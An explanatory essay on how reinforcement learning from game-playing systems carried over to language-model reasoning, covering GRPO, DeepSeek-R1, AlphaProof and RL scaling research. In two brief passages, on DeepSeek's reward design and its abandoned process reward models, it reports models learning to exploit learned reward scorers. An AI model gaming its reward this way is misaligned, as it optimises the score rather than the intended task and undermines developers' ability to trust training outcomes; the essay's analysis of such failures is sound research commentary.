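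The Dota team had tried this order of training on a small scale in 2017. Brockman trained a network on recorded games to copy creep blocking, in which a hero slows down the computer-controlled soldiers on its own side by standing in their way. The network learned the movements but not when to use them, and zigzagged even when no soldiers were nearby. A colleague then trained it further with reinforcement learning, which Brockman said solved the problem.

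OpenAI's reuse of PPO shows that the algorithm was general, but OpenAI scaled up language models' initial training on text more than their training with PPO. According to the InstructGPT paper, training the largest version with PPO took 60 petaflop/s-days, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3's original training on text. The PPO training therefore used less than 2% as much compute as the original training, and less than a tenth as much as OpenAI Five. The use of PPO on language models also did not depend on Dota. OpenAI had been training agents on human preferences since 2017 with older policy-gradient methods, and PPO was its standard replacement for them.

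### What language research showed independently

McGrew named three ideas as the foundations of modern AI: transformer-based language models, scaled pre-training, and reasoning. He did not include Dota or any other game.

The network behind the sentiment neuron was an LSTM, which reads a text one piece at a time, so extra processors are of limited help with any single text. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in June 2017, handles every position in the training text at once and so suits chips that do thousands of calculations in parallel. OpenAI published GPT-1 in June 2018. The company had trained a transformer to predict the next word in thousands of books, then adapted it to other tasks with a little further training, and it set records on most of them. OpenAI therefore had its own evidence for pre-training two weeks before it announced OpenAI Five, which used PPO to play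 the five-player game.

Researchers had also begun to measure how supervised learning improved with scale. In December 2017 a team at Baidu, the Chinese technology company, reported that errors in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition fell along predictable curves as the training data grew. OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* followed in January 2020, written by a group that included McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, who had earlier worked on the gradient noise scale. It found that a language model's prediction error was proportional to compute to the power of −0.05, given the best model size for each compute budget. Ten times the compute thus reduced the error by about 11%.

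Although the reduction was only 11%, the trend was regular enough to forecast what a much larger model would achieve, which made it a far better basis for an expensive run than an analogy with Dota. The same researchers also found that transformers made better use of long texts than LSTMs and that their advantage increased as models grew, so scaling worked in language partly because of a new network design.

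### The Bitter Lesson

In March 2019, Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, published the best-known argument for scale, *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). He argued from 70 years of AI research that general methods that make use of computation eventually outperform the alternatives. He observed that researchers keep building their own knowledge of a problem into their programs. This is satisfying and helps at first, but progress then levels off, and a simpler approach based on search or learning overtakes theirs once computation becomes cheap enough.

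Rich Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" takes its examples from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In Go, he wrote, researchers put enormous effort into using human knowledge to avoid search, and those efforts proved irrelevant or worse once others applied search effectively at scale. He also credited self-play, which let programs learn to judge positions. In speech recognition, statistical methods were beating programs built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract as early as the 1970s. The essay does not mention Dota or language models.

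Sutton's argument differs from the lesson that existing algorithms scale, since he contrasted general methods with built-in human knowledge rather than old algorithms with new ones. AlphaGo Zero's learning rule and the transformer were both new, but they fit his argument because they made use of more computation.

Some of the game evidence fits Sutton's argument less well. KataGo's Go-specific features sped up its learning, and AlphaStar depended heavily on human games. Sutton could reply that both are examples of the short-term gains he described. He attributes the pattern to the falling cost of computation, but this explanation is incomplete for the period, because laboratories increased compute mostly by paying to run more chips in parallel.

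Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" gave believers in scale a history and a name for their view, but it couldn't have started OpenAI's turn to language, because GPT-2 had come out a month earlier. Training on human writing also doesn't obviously follow Sutton's advice, since he wanted agents that make discoveries themselves, "not which contain what we have discovered". In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he criticised language models for imitating people instead of learning from experience.

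### The same results at DeepMind

DeepMind's history suggests that success in games was not enough to make a laboratory bet on language models. DeepMind had beaten Lee Sedol in 2016, more than a year before OpenAI's Dota bot beat a professional, and its parent company had invented the transformer. Sutskever estimated in July 2017 that DeepMind had rented 5,000 graphics processors from Google's other AI laboratory for AlphaGo alone. Yet DeepMind did not publish Gopher, its first language model larger than GPT-3, until December 2021, 19 months after OpenAI's GPT-3 paper.

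DeepMind's researchers drew a different conclusion from similar evidence. In the 2021 paper *Reward Is Enough*, Silver, Sutton and two colleagues proposed that maximising reward in a rich environment could produce all the abilities associated with intelligence, including language. The comparison suggests that OpenAI chose to work on language more because of its early results with text, and perhaps its need to raise money, than because of its success in games. But two laboratories are too few to isolate a cause, and DeepMind also had other priorities, such as predicting protein structures.

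### What a game could reveal about text

Two findings from Dota were likely to carry over to text prediction because it, like PPO, adjusts a neural network's parameters by gradient descent. One network could keep improving through months of training on thousands of machines, and an apparent limit of an algorithm might be a bug or a shortage of compute.

In one respect, text prediction is an easier problem than Dota. A language model's loss on each word is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the word that came next, so raising p from 0.25 to 0.5 lowers the loss from 1.39 to 0.69. A text of 20,000 words therefore provides 20,000 corrections, while a Dota game with as many decisions provides far less feedback. OpenAI Five succeeded with long horizons, but predicting the next word does not require that skill.

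Other differences made the inference from games much riskier. An agent in self-play can always produce more games, whereas the supply of human writing is limited. A higher win rate is also what a Dota team wants, but nobody wants a low prediction error for its own sake. Researchers could find out only by training language models whether a lower error brings useful abilities, such as translating or answering questions.

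The closest counterpart to text prediction in the game projects was imitation learning. AlphaGo Zero's success without human games made imitation look like the weaker method. A researcher who relied on that result would have bet on self-play, as Sutskever did in June 2017. AlphaStar, which combined imitation with reinforcement learning, was a better guide, but DeepMind did not publish its full results until October 2019, after OpenAI had trained GPT-2 and begun to tune it with PPO.

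## What reasoning models took from AlphaGo

GPT-3 started its answer immediately and wrote it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A reasoning model first writes a chain of thought, in which it can try an approach, check it and start again. OpenAI released o1, the first such model to attract wide attention, in September 2024. The company said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach o1 to use its chain of thought well, and that results improved both with more training and with more time to think. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes both trends as logarithmic, so each doubling of compute improves results by roughly the same amount.

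OpenAI did not publish o1's learning rule or its rewards, and it hid the raw chain of thought from users. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published the method behind its own reasoning model in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model solved 79.8% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, compared with 79.2% for o1.

### AlphaGo's parts and their counterparts

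Reasoning models have a rough counterpart for each main part of AlphaGo:

| AlphaGo | Reasoning model | What carries over | What doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rules that score a finished game | Automatic check of the final answer | Feedback without a human judge | The rules also generate new positions, but somebody has to supply the questions |
| Self-play games | Many sampled answers to one question | The model makes its own training data | There is no opponent that improves along with the model |
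| Tree search before a move | A longer chain of thought | More computation per decision gives better results | The network writes the working itself, without a separate search program |
| Imitating human moves | Pretraining on text | The model starts out good enough to earn some rewards | AlphaGo Zero did not need this step |

The lack of an opponent matters most at the start of training. When two random players play Go, one of them still wins, so an untrained program wins half its games against itself and can learn from the results. But a network with random parameters almost never answers a maths question correctly, so it has almost nothing to learn from.

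Pretraining solves that problem, but it makes the recipe look more like the 2016 AlphaGo, which combined imitation with a policy gradient, than like AlphaGo Zero, which used neither.

The policy gradient's tendency to narrow a network's choices has also reappeared in reasoning models. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared a 14-billion-parameter model's answers to 240 questions before and after reinforcement learning. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66.

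### How DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned

In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe training DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the simpler of DeepSeek's two reasoning models, purely by reinforcement learning. They started from a model with 671 billion parameters that had only learned to predict text. They skipped the usual next stage, in which a model imitates worked solutions, because they suspected that human examples would limit what the model tried.

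At each training step, the model writes 16 answers to each of 32 questions. For a maths question, a program compares the final answer with a stored one and gives a reward of 1 or 0. For a programming question, it runs the code against a set of tests. The model gets a second reward, with the same weight, for putting its reasoning and its answer between the right markers. Guo and colleagues did not use a neural network to score the reasoning, because they had found that models learn to exploit such networks during long training.

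The learning rule is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek had published in 2024 with an earlier maths model. It replaces PPO's critic with a comparison between answers to the same question. The advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

With groups of four answers, and leaving out the reward for format, the advantages are:

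| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.43 | +0.58 | −1.73 |

Training strongly reinforces a rare correct answer and strongly discourages a rare mistake. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A fixed set of questions therefore becomes less useful as the model improves and gets more of them right every time. Every part of an answer gets the same advantage, so training also reinforces any wrong steps the model took on its way to a correct result.

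Training then maximises an objective that keeps PPO's clip:

J = (1/G) Σ [ min( ratioᵢ · Aᵢ, clip(ratioᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aᵢ ) − β · Dᵢ ]

G is the number of answers in the group, and the ratio is PPO's, taken over a whole answer. Dᵢ penalises the model for moving away from a reference copy of itself. This penalty was weak. With β at 0.001, it was only about 0.0002 for an answer that had become twice as likely as under the reference copy, and DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps. The clip was also loose, at least for the second model, DeepSeek-R1. In the first stage of its reinforcement learning, ε was 10, compared with 0.2 for OpenAI Five, so the clip stopped reinforcing an answer only once it had become 11 times as likely.

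DeepSeek dropped the critic partly to save memory, since a critic is usually about as large as the policy. A critic would also have to predict from a partial answer whether the final result will be right, which is difficult when the model often revises its answer partway through. In a test on a smaller model, PPO did much worse than GRPO when λ was set to its usual 0.95. This setting controls how much direct weight a reward has on earlier tokens, without relying on the critic. At 0.95, a reward loses over 99% of that weight within 100 tokens. With λ at 1, the reward has full weight on every token, and PPO came close to GRPO.

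GRPO was a standard algorithm by the test applied to the game projects, because DeepSeek had published it before this project and kept its core update. PPO gave nearly the same result, which suggests that the exact update rule was not essential.

### Accuracy and answer length

Over 10,400 training steps, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Using the most common of 16 answers to each question raised its accuracy to 86.7%. At 512 answers per step, it learned from about 5.3 million answers, close to the 4.9 million games in AlphaGo Zero's first training run.

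DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training, although it was not rewarded for length. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and length jumped, apparently because some questions had needed more tokens than the old limit allowed. AlphaGo Zero's training had the opposite effect, since it taught the network to find in one evaluation what had previously taken a search.

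Guo and colleagues highlight a moment in training when the model suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often as it rechecked its work. They present this as a strategy the model developed by itself. However, the pretraining data contained a lot of mathematical reasoning, along with web pages of answers written by OpenAI's models, so the model had probably seen people and other models correct themselves. To rule out examples from earlier reasoning models, DeepSeek also applied reinforcement learning to a 7-billion-parameter maths model released before o1. It scored 22.3% on the AIME, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version, so reinforcement learning helped even without those examples.

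DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To train DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek added examples in a more readable style and reward models for general questions, which brought back some of the human guidance it had left out of R1-Zero's training.

### Why DeepSeek gave up tree search

DeepSeek tried to copy AlphaGo more closely. *DeepSeek-R1* describes prompting a model to divide its answers into marked steps, then using Monte Carlo tree search and a value network to look for good sequences of steps. The researchers trained the model and the value network on the answers the search found and repeated the process, much as AlphaGo Zero did.

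The search had far more possibilities to cover than in a board game, because a text can continue in many more ways than a game can. The researchers limited how many continuations the search could try from each point, but it then tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. It also depended on the value network to evaluate unfinished answers, and that network was hard to train. Search could still improve a finished model's answers, but the researchers could not reproduce the repeated improvement that had made AlphaGo strong.

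They also tried process reward models, which score each step of an answer instead of only the result. It was hard to define a step in general reasoning and harder to tell whether one was correct. Automatic labels were unreliable, and human labels were too slow to produce in large numbers. The model also learned to exploit the scores. They found process reward models useful for choosing among finished answers, but not worth the extra computation in large-scale training. They added that these failures don't prove that either method can't produce good reasoning models.

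### AlphaProof and the proof checker

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof got AlphaZero's method to work in mathematics. Hubert and colleagues had it write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. An action is a tactic, a short command that moves the proof forward. Each tactic receives a reward of −1, so shorter proofs score higher. A network with 3 billion parameters suggests tactics and estimates how many more the proof needs, and a tree search uses both outputs.

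Lean removes several of the obstacles DeepSeek met. It defines what a step is and rejects invalid ones, and the search compares a limited sample of whole tactics instead of individual tokens. Hubert and colleagues still had to change the search, because a tactic can split a proof into parts that all need proving. If one part needs five more tactics and another needs nine, the program values the position at −9, counting only the longer part. This encourages it to divide proofs into parts of similar difficulty.

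Mathematics also has no equivalent of the empty Go board, from which self-play can reach every other position. AlphaProof needed a huge supply of separate problems, so a language model translated about 1 million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements. Many translations were inaccurate, but this did little harm because AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove any statement and Lean would check the result.

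Before reinforcement learning, AlphaProof's network learned to predict about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then imitated 300,000 steps from human proofs. The main training took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to 4,000 chips for 20 days. As with AlphaGo Zero, training reduced the need for search. The final network solved about 30% of past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad with 300 simulations, while earlier versions solved fewer even with far more simulations.

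For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generates variants of the problem, such as simpler cases, and trains on them before trying again. Its success rate on past Olympiad problems, excluding geometry, rose with the compute spent on each one:

| Compute per problem | Method | Problems solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 TPU-minutes | Search | 33.2% |
| 12 TPU-hours | Search | 43.7% |
| 50 TPU-days | Training on variants | 53.9% |
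| 500 TPU-days | Training on variants | 58.3% |

At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest, after two to three days of extra training on each. Another DeepMind program solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. Experts had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and a Gemini language model had generated candidate answers for problems that required one.

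AlphaProof shows that AlphaZero-style search can work in mathematics, but not that it is necessary. In July 2025, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs in ordinary language. AI systems have since moved on to research problems, but OpenAI and Anthropic have not published full training methods for their strongest models, so outsiders can't tell how much tree search, proof checkers or self-generated problems contributed to them. Even when a Lean proof confirms that a model's result is correct, it doesn't show whether Lean was used in training the model.

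### Self-play without an opponent

A model can also write its own problems. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained one language model both to set programming puzzles and to solve them. Each puzzle has a program, an input and an output, one of which is hidden. If the program doubles a number and adds 3, the model might have to work out that an input of 5 gives 13, find an input that gives 13, or write the program from examples. A computer runs the code to check both the puzzle and the answer.

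The solver earns a reward for being right. The setter's reward depends on the solver's average success rate, s:

reward = 1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and 0 otherwise

If the solver succeeds in one of eight attempts, the setter's reward is 0.875, and if it succeeds in seven, the reward is 0.125. The setter gets no reward for a puzzle that the solver always or never gets right. This restores part of what an opponent provides in Go, since the setter has to find harder puzzles as the solver improves. The formula favours puzzles that the solver almost always fails, although Zhao and colleagues say that moderately difficult ones get the highest reward.

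Training only on these puzzles raised the average maths scores of two 7-billion-parameter models by 10.9 and 15.2 points. Across maths and programming, the best model scored an average of 1.8 points higher than earlier models trained on thousands of human-chosen questions. Larger models gained more, with models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters improving by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. But the "zero data" in the paper's title refers only to the puzzles, because all the models had already learned from large amounts of human text and code.

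### Whether to start from human text

Silver and Sutton think AI still has to make the larger change that AlphaGo Zero represented, which is to learn from experience instead of human data. In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they argued that human data is running out as a source of progress, and that imitating people can't lead to discoveries beyond what people know. They wanted agents that learn over long periods by acting in the world, with rewards based on measurable results instead of human judgements. They saw AlphaProof as an early example.

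Silver left DeepMind and in January 2026 became a director of Ineffable Intelligence, a new company that aims to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*, reports that the company raised $1.1 billion that April at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest seed round ever in Europe. Its cofounders include Chris Apps, Wojciech Czarnecki and Junhyuk Oh, who worked on AlphaStar, and Lasse Espeholt, the lead author of the IMPALA paper. Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, reports that the company chose Google Cloud to supply its computing in June but had no product. The investment shows that some people who worked on the game projects believe in the approach, but it isn't evidence that it works.

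Sutton's objection to language models is not only about the shortage of data. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview about their new company, Oak Lab, he says language models are about a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake". They argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent must keep correcting its knowledge as long as it acts. On this view, a separate training phase is a mistake whether the data comes from people or from a machine.

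The main reply is that pretraining makes exploration possible. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, and 1.6% of groups of 16 guesses would contain a correct one. DeepSeek's base model was right 15.6% of the time. If all the questions were equally hard, 93% of its groups of 16 answers would contain a correct one to learn from. A network with random parameters would do much worse than random guessing, since it would rarely write a number in the right place.

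DeepSeek's other experiments support this reply. Its first attempts, with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, did not meaningfully improve AIME scores because the models started repeating themselves as their answers grew longer. Larger models improved, and so did a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in maths, so what a model had already learned probably mattered as well as its size. Imitation also remained useful. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 47.0% on the AIME after its own reinforcement learning, while one trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's answers scored 72.6%.

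Even AlphaProof, which Silver helped to build, started from human text and proofs. None of these systems learned to reason without that start, so the evidence shows that pretraining helps but not that it is necessary. Nor do they resolve Sutton's complaint that learning stops when training ends, though AlphaProof comes closest because it keeps training on the problem it is trying to solve.

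## Whether reinforcement learning on language models scales as it did in games

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that reinforcement learning (RL) for DeepSeek-R1-Zero took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the model's pretraining compute. DeepSeek could have used about 27 times as much compute for RL before it matched pretraining. Other laboratories soon increased their RL compute. OpenAI used more than ten times as much for o3 as for o1, and xAI made a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4.

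Newer disclosures give less information about RL on its own. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) compares the resources now needed for frontier post-training (all training after pretraining) with those needed for pretraining in early 2023. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. That total includes RL, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), but Anthropic did not give RL's share. 10²⁶ operations is about 1.2 million petaflop/s-days, or 1,500 times what OpenAI Five had used by its match with OG.

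### A curve that levels off

Khatri and colleagues, who worked mostly at Meta, spent over 400,000 GPU-hours testing whether short RL runs can predict long ones. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems with checkable answers. They then measured its pass rate, the average share of correct answers, on 1,000 problems held back from the same collection. After the first 1,500 GPU-hours or so, the pass rate followed an S-shaped curve:

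R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, C is the compute used so far, and A is the ceiling the pass rate approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

In the longest run, of 100,000 GPU-hours, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 and used it to predict the rest. The fit gave A = 0.645, C_mid = 10,909 and B = 1.70. If the model had started at a pass rate of 30%, a figure chosen here for illustration, the curve would give:

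| GPU-hours | Share of the total gain | Pass rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,909 | 50% | 47% |
| 25,000 | 80% | 58% |
| 50,000 | 93% | 62.1% |
| 100,000 | 98% | 63.7% |
| 200,000 | 99% | 64.3% |

The actual run closely matched the prediction. However, the second 50,000 hours covered only the last, nearly flat part of the curve, where large errors were unlikely. A run with a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, was a somewhat harder test, because the researchers predicted its results up to 45,000 hours from the first 16,000. Predictions also depended on the type of curve used. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, put the ceiling of the 100,000-hour run at 100% when fitted to the same data.

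Hex also had a ceiling, but there it was perfect play. This model levelled off with more than a third of its answers still wrong. The ceiling depends on the model and the training set-up, so extra compute can also go into raising it:

| Set-up | GPU-hours to half the gain | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8-billion-parameter model | 2,542 | 61.0% |
| Same model, longer answers | 11,272 | 64.5% |
| Same model, larger batch | 10,909 | 64.5% |
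| Llama 4 Scout | 4,242 | 71.0% |

Longer answers and larger batches slowed learning at first but led to better results later. Scout overtook the smaller model with a sixth as much RL compute, although Scout's pretraining took more compute.

### Actors and learners again

Generating a long answer takes much longer than training on it. In most of these experiments, 64 of the 80 GPUs generated answers and 16 updated the model. This is the same split between actors and learners that IMPALA used, and it brings back policy lag.

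One common arrangement alternates between generating answers and training on them. The generators produce enough answers for eight updates, and the trainers then use them, so the later updates rely on data from an older model. Khatri and colleagues found that PipelineRL reached a similar ceiling faster because the processors spent less time idle. In PipelineRL, the generators receive new parameters after every update, even halfway through an answer, so a single answer can come from several versions of the model. The trainers pause if they get more than eight updates ahead.

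To correct for the remaining lag, they used a learning rule called CISPO, which multiplies each token's policy-gradient update by a truncated weight:

weight = min(ε, π(token) / μ(token))

Here π is the token's probability under the model in training and μ is its probability under the version that generated it. V-trace truncates the same ratio in its policy update. Suppose a token in a correct answer had a probability of 5% when it was generated and has 40% now, so the ratio is 8. PPO's clip would stop reinforcing the token, while CISPO with ε at 5 would continue to reinforce it with a weight of 5.

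CISPO worked about equally well with limits of 4, 5 and 8, while rules with a PPO-style clip were very sensitive to the limit. This reverses the earlier result on simulated robots, where PPO's objective beat V-trace's policy update, so the best learning rule seems to depend on the task.

### What raises the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues began with a rule close to GRPO and changed one thing at a time. Replacing its clipped objective with CISPO raised the ceiling considerably. The generators and trainers ran the model with different software and computed slightly different probabilities for the same token, which distorted the probability ratio in the objective. Computing the final layer more precisely in both also raised the ceiling, from 52% to 61%, so part of the algorithm's apparent limit was rounding error. Other choices, such as how to average the loss or rescale the advantages, mostly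 affected speed.

They combined the best options into a recipe called ScaleRL, then removed them one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. This time the removals mainly changed the speed, and the ceiling stayed within about 2 points, which is the margin of error. Even undoing the numerical fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, though the fix still helped Scout. The parts of the recipe seem to protect against some of the same problems, so the benefit of each depends on which others are present.

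ScaleRL supports the lesson that existing algorithms scale, since it combines published methods rather than introducing a new learning rule. But several of those methods were only months old, and some were fixes for problems with GRPO. The differences in ceiling are also evidence against relying on compute alone, because more training can't close the gap between a recipe that levels off at 52% and one that levels off at 61%.

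The comparison with DeepSeek's recipe needs more caution. In these tests, GRPO became unstable after 6,000 GPU-hours, as more answers ran into the length limit. The tests used a clip ratio of 0.2, whereas DeepSeek used 10 in the first stage of training R1. DeepSeek also trained a far larger model, and the results with Scout suggest that larger models are more stable.

### A straight line or an S-curve

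Other researchers describe RL's gains with a simpler logarithmic law, like the trend reported for o1:

R(C) = R₀ + b · log(C / C_ref)

Here C_ref is a reference amount of compute, R₀ is the score at that point and b is the slope. This linear trend cannot continue forever, since a model at 60% that gained 3 points per doubling of compute would pass 100% after 14 doublings. But the middle of an S-curve is nearly straight when compute is on a logarithmic scale, so the two laws can be hard to tell apart.

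Cheng and colleagues fitted a straight line and an S-curve to the first 200 steps of two RL runs with a 14-billion-parameter model, and both fitted well. They then continued the runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The run on maths problems stayed closer to the straight line, while the run on maths and code levelled off as the S-curve predicted. Forecasts were reliable for maths but less so for coding and planning. Khatri and colleagues had tested their forecasts mainly on problems from the training collection, so their success does not guarantee equally good forecasts for other skills.

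The same study found that gains in maths did not always carry over to other tasks. After a Qwen model and a Gemma model trained on identical maths problems, their performance on many other tasks changed in opposite directions.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

RL might only make a model more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. To test this, researchers sample many answers to each problem and calculate pass@N, the share of problems with at least one correct answer in N attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

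Suppose a model solves one problem half the time and another 1% of the time. After RL, it solves the first 95% of the time and never solves the second. Its average accuracy rises from 25.5% to 47.5%. But given 1,024 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only the first.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues reported that their trained models did better than the base models with few attempts and worse with many. Liu, Diao and colleagues got a different result with longer training. In *ProRL* (2025), they trained a small model for about 2,000 steps on a mixture of reasoning tasks and found solution strategies beyond those of the original model.

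Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed that checking the reasoning as well as the final answer can change the comparison. Guessing is a serious problem with so many attempts. The AIME has 1,000 possible answers, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one.

Cheng and colleagues found both patterns in 2026. Most often, and especially in maths, RL raised accuracy on a single attempt but lowered pass@1,024. On BoxNet, a task that the original Qwen model rarely solved, RL raised single-attempt accuracy from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1,024 from 34% to 51%. Adding code to the training problems reversed the direction of the change on a programming benchmark.

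They also found that 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy absent from the original model's 16 answers to the same question. This is weak evidence that RL created new strategies, because if the original model used a strategy 2% of the time, a sample of 16 answers would miss it 72% of the time. Cheng and colleagues proved, in a simplified mathematical model, that RL can widen the range of problems a language model solves just by making rare strategies more common.

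Whether RL has given a model a new ability or made an existing one more reliable depends partly on how many attempts are allowed. AlphaGo Zero's untrained network could also have played any of the moves it later used, but it would almost never have combined them into a good game. If a language model's chance of finding a solution rises from one in a billion to one in ten, the ability is new for practical purposes. The experiments show that RL can do this for some rare solutions but can also make others harder to find.

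### How much a reward can teach

Pretraining corrects a model's prediction at every token, while a pass/fail reward gives one result for a whole answer. That result carries at most one bit of information, when success and failure are equally likely, and only 0.08 bits when the model succeeds 1% of the time. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that the shift from pretraining to RL cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. Longer tasks make the problem worse because the model has to write more before each reward.

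AlphaGo Zero and OpenAI Five largely avoided this problem because AlphaGo Zero trained on search targets and OpenAI Five received frequent rewards. R1-Zero had neither, and its 5.3 million answers provided at most 5.3 million bits about correctness, or less than a megabyte. Yet its AIME accuracy rose fivefold, so a bit from RL can evidently improve a model far more than an average bit from text. The result also fits the view that RL mostly selects among strategies the model already has, which requires less information than learning them from scratch.

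Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* also compares RL with longer thinking, using OpenAI's published results. Matching the gain from 100 times as much computation per answer typically takes 10,000 times as much RL compute. Ord argues that RL looked impressive because it started from a low base, and that further increases on this scale will soon be impractical. For R1-Zero, a 10,000-fold increase would mean 375 times the compute of its pretraining. Most future gains would then have to come from longer answers, which cost money every time someone uses the model.

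*How well does RL scale*, an online version of the argument, estimates that matching the jump from one GPT generation to the next would take about 1,000,000 times as much RL compute. It assumes that 100 times more pretraining is worth about 1,000 times more computation per answer, and that RL compute must grow by twice as many factors of ten as computation per answer to achieve the same gain. The estimate depends heavily on the first assumption. Jones's exchange rate for Hex, applied twice, gives 225 instead of 1,000, which lowers the RL requirement to about 50,000 times as much compute.

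Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) calls Ord's framing useful but argues that data on RL scaling is limited and that the cost of reaching a given capability falls quickly. ScaleRL supports the second point, since better recipes and a larger model each reached the same pass rate with less RL compute. These improvements weaken Ord's cost forecast, but they do not show that running the same recipe for longer is efficient.

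### Algorithms and compute in 2026

Kaplan's disclosure suggests how much post-training adds to the largest models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before RL. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4o and o3 also had similar losses but scored 127 and 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to RL. Some of it probably came from o3's longer thinking, and Anthropic did not test all the models with the same settings.

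RL may also explain why progress sped up. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on Epoch's own index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincides with the appearance of reasoning models, though it came five months before the release of o1. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist argued in November 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had each about doubled their rate of progress once, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. If large-scale RL caused both accelerations, it may have given each company a one-time increase in its rate of progress. Others attribute Anthropic's later acceleration to AI agents that help with research.

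Kaplan, who co-wrote OpenAI's 2020 paper on scaling laws, now says that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent gains in capability, though he still thinks compute may be the most important resource for AI research. His colleague Sam McCandlish said Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors but cannot see their figures, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take less than 3 × 10²⁴ in two years.

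Such estimates do not cleanly separate algorithms from compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many new methods help little in small runs and much more in large ones. In his invented example, a network design saves 10% at 10²⁰ operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. An estimate made at the larger scale would attribute to the algorithm a gain that nobody could have obtained without the compute.

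Finding better algorithms also takes compute, because researchers have to test their ideas. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. In this model, doubling research compute alone speeds up progress by 37%. METR, an independent evaluator, had attributed 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to help from AI. If Anthropic expanded its research compute to keep up with that help, as Tadepalli assumes, AI's share falls below half. Anthropic's figure of 10²⁶ operations covers training a finished model but not the experiments that made it efficient.
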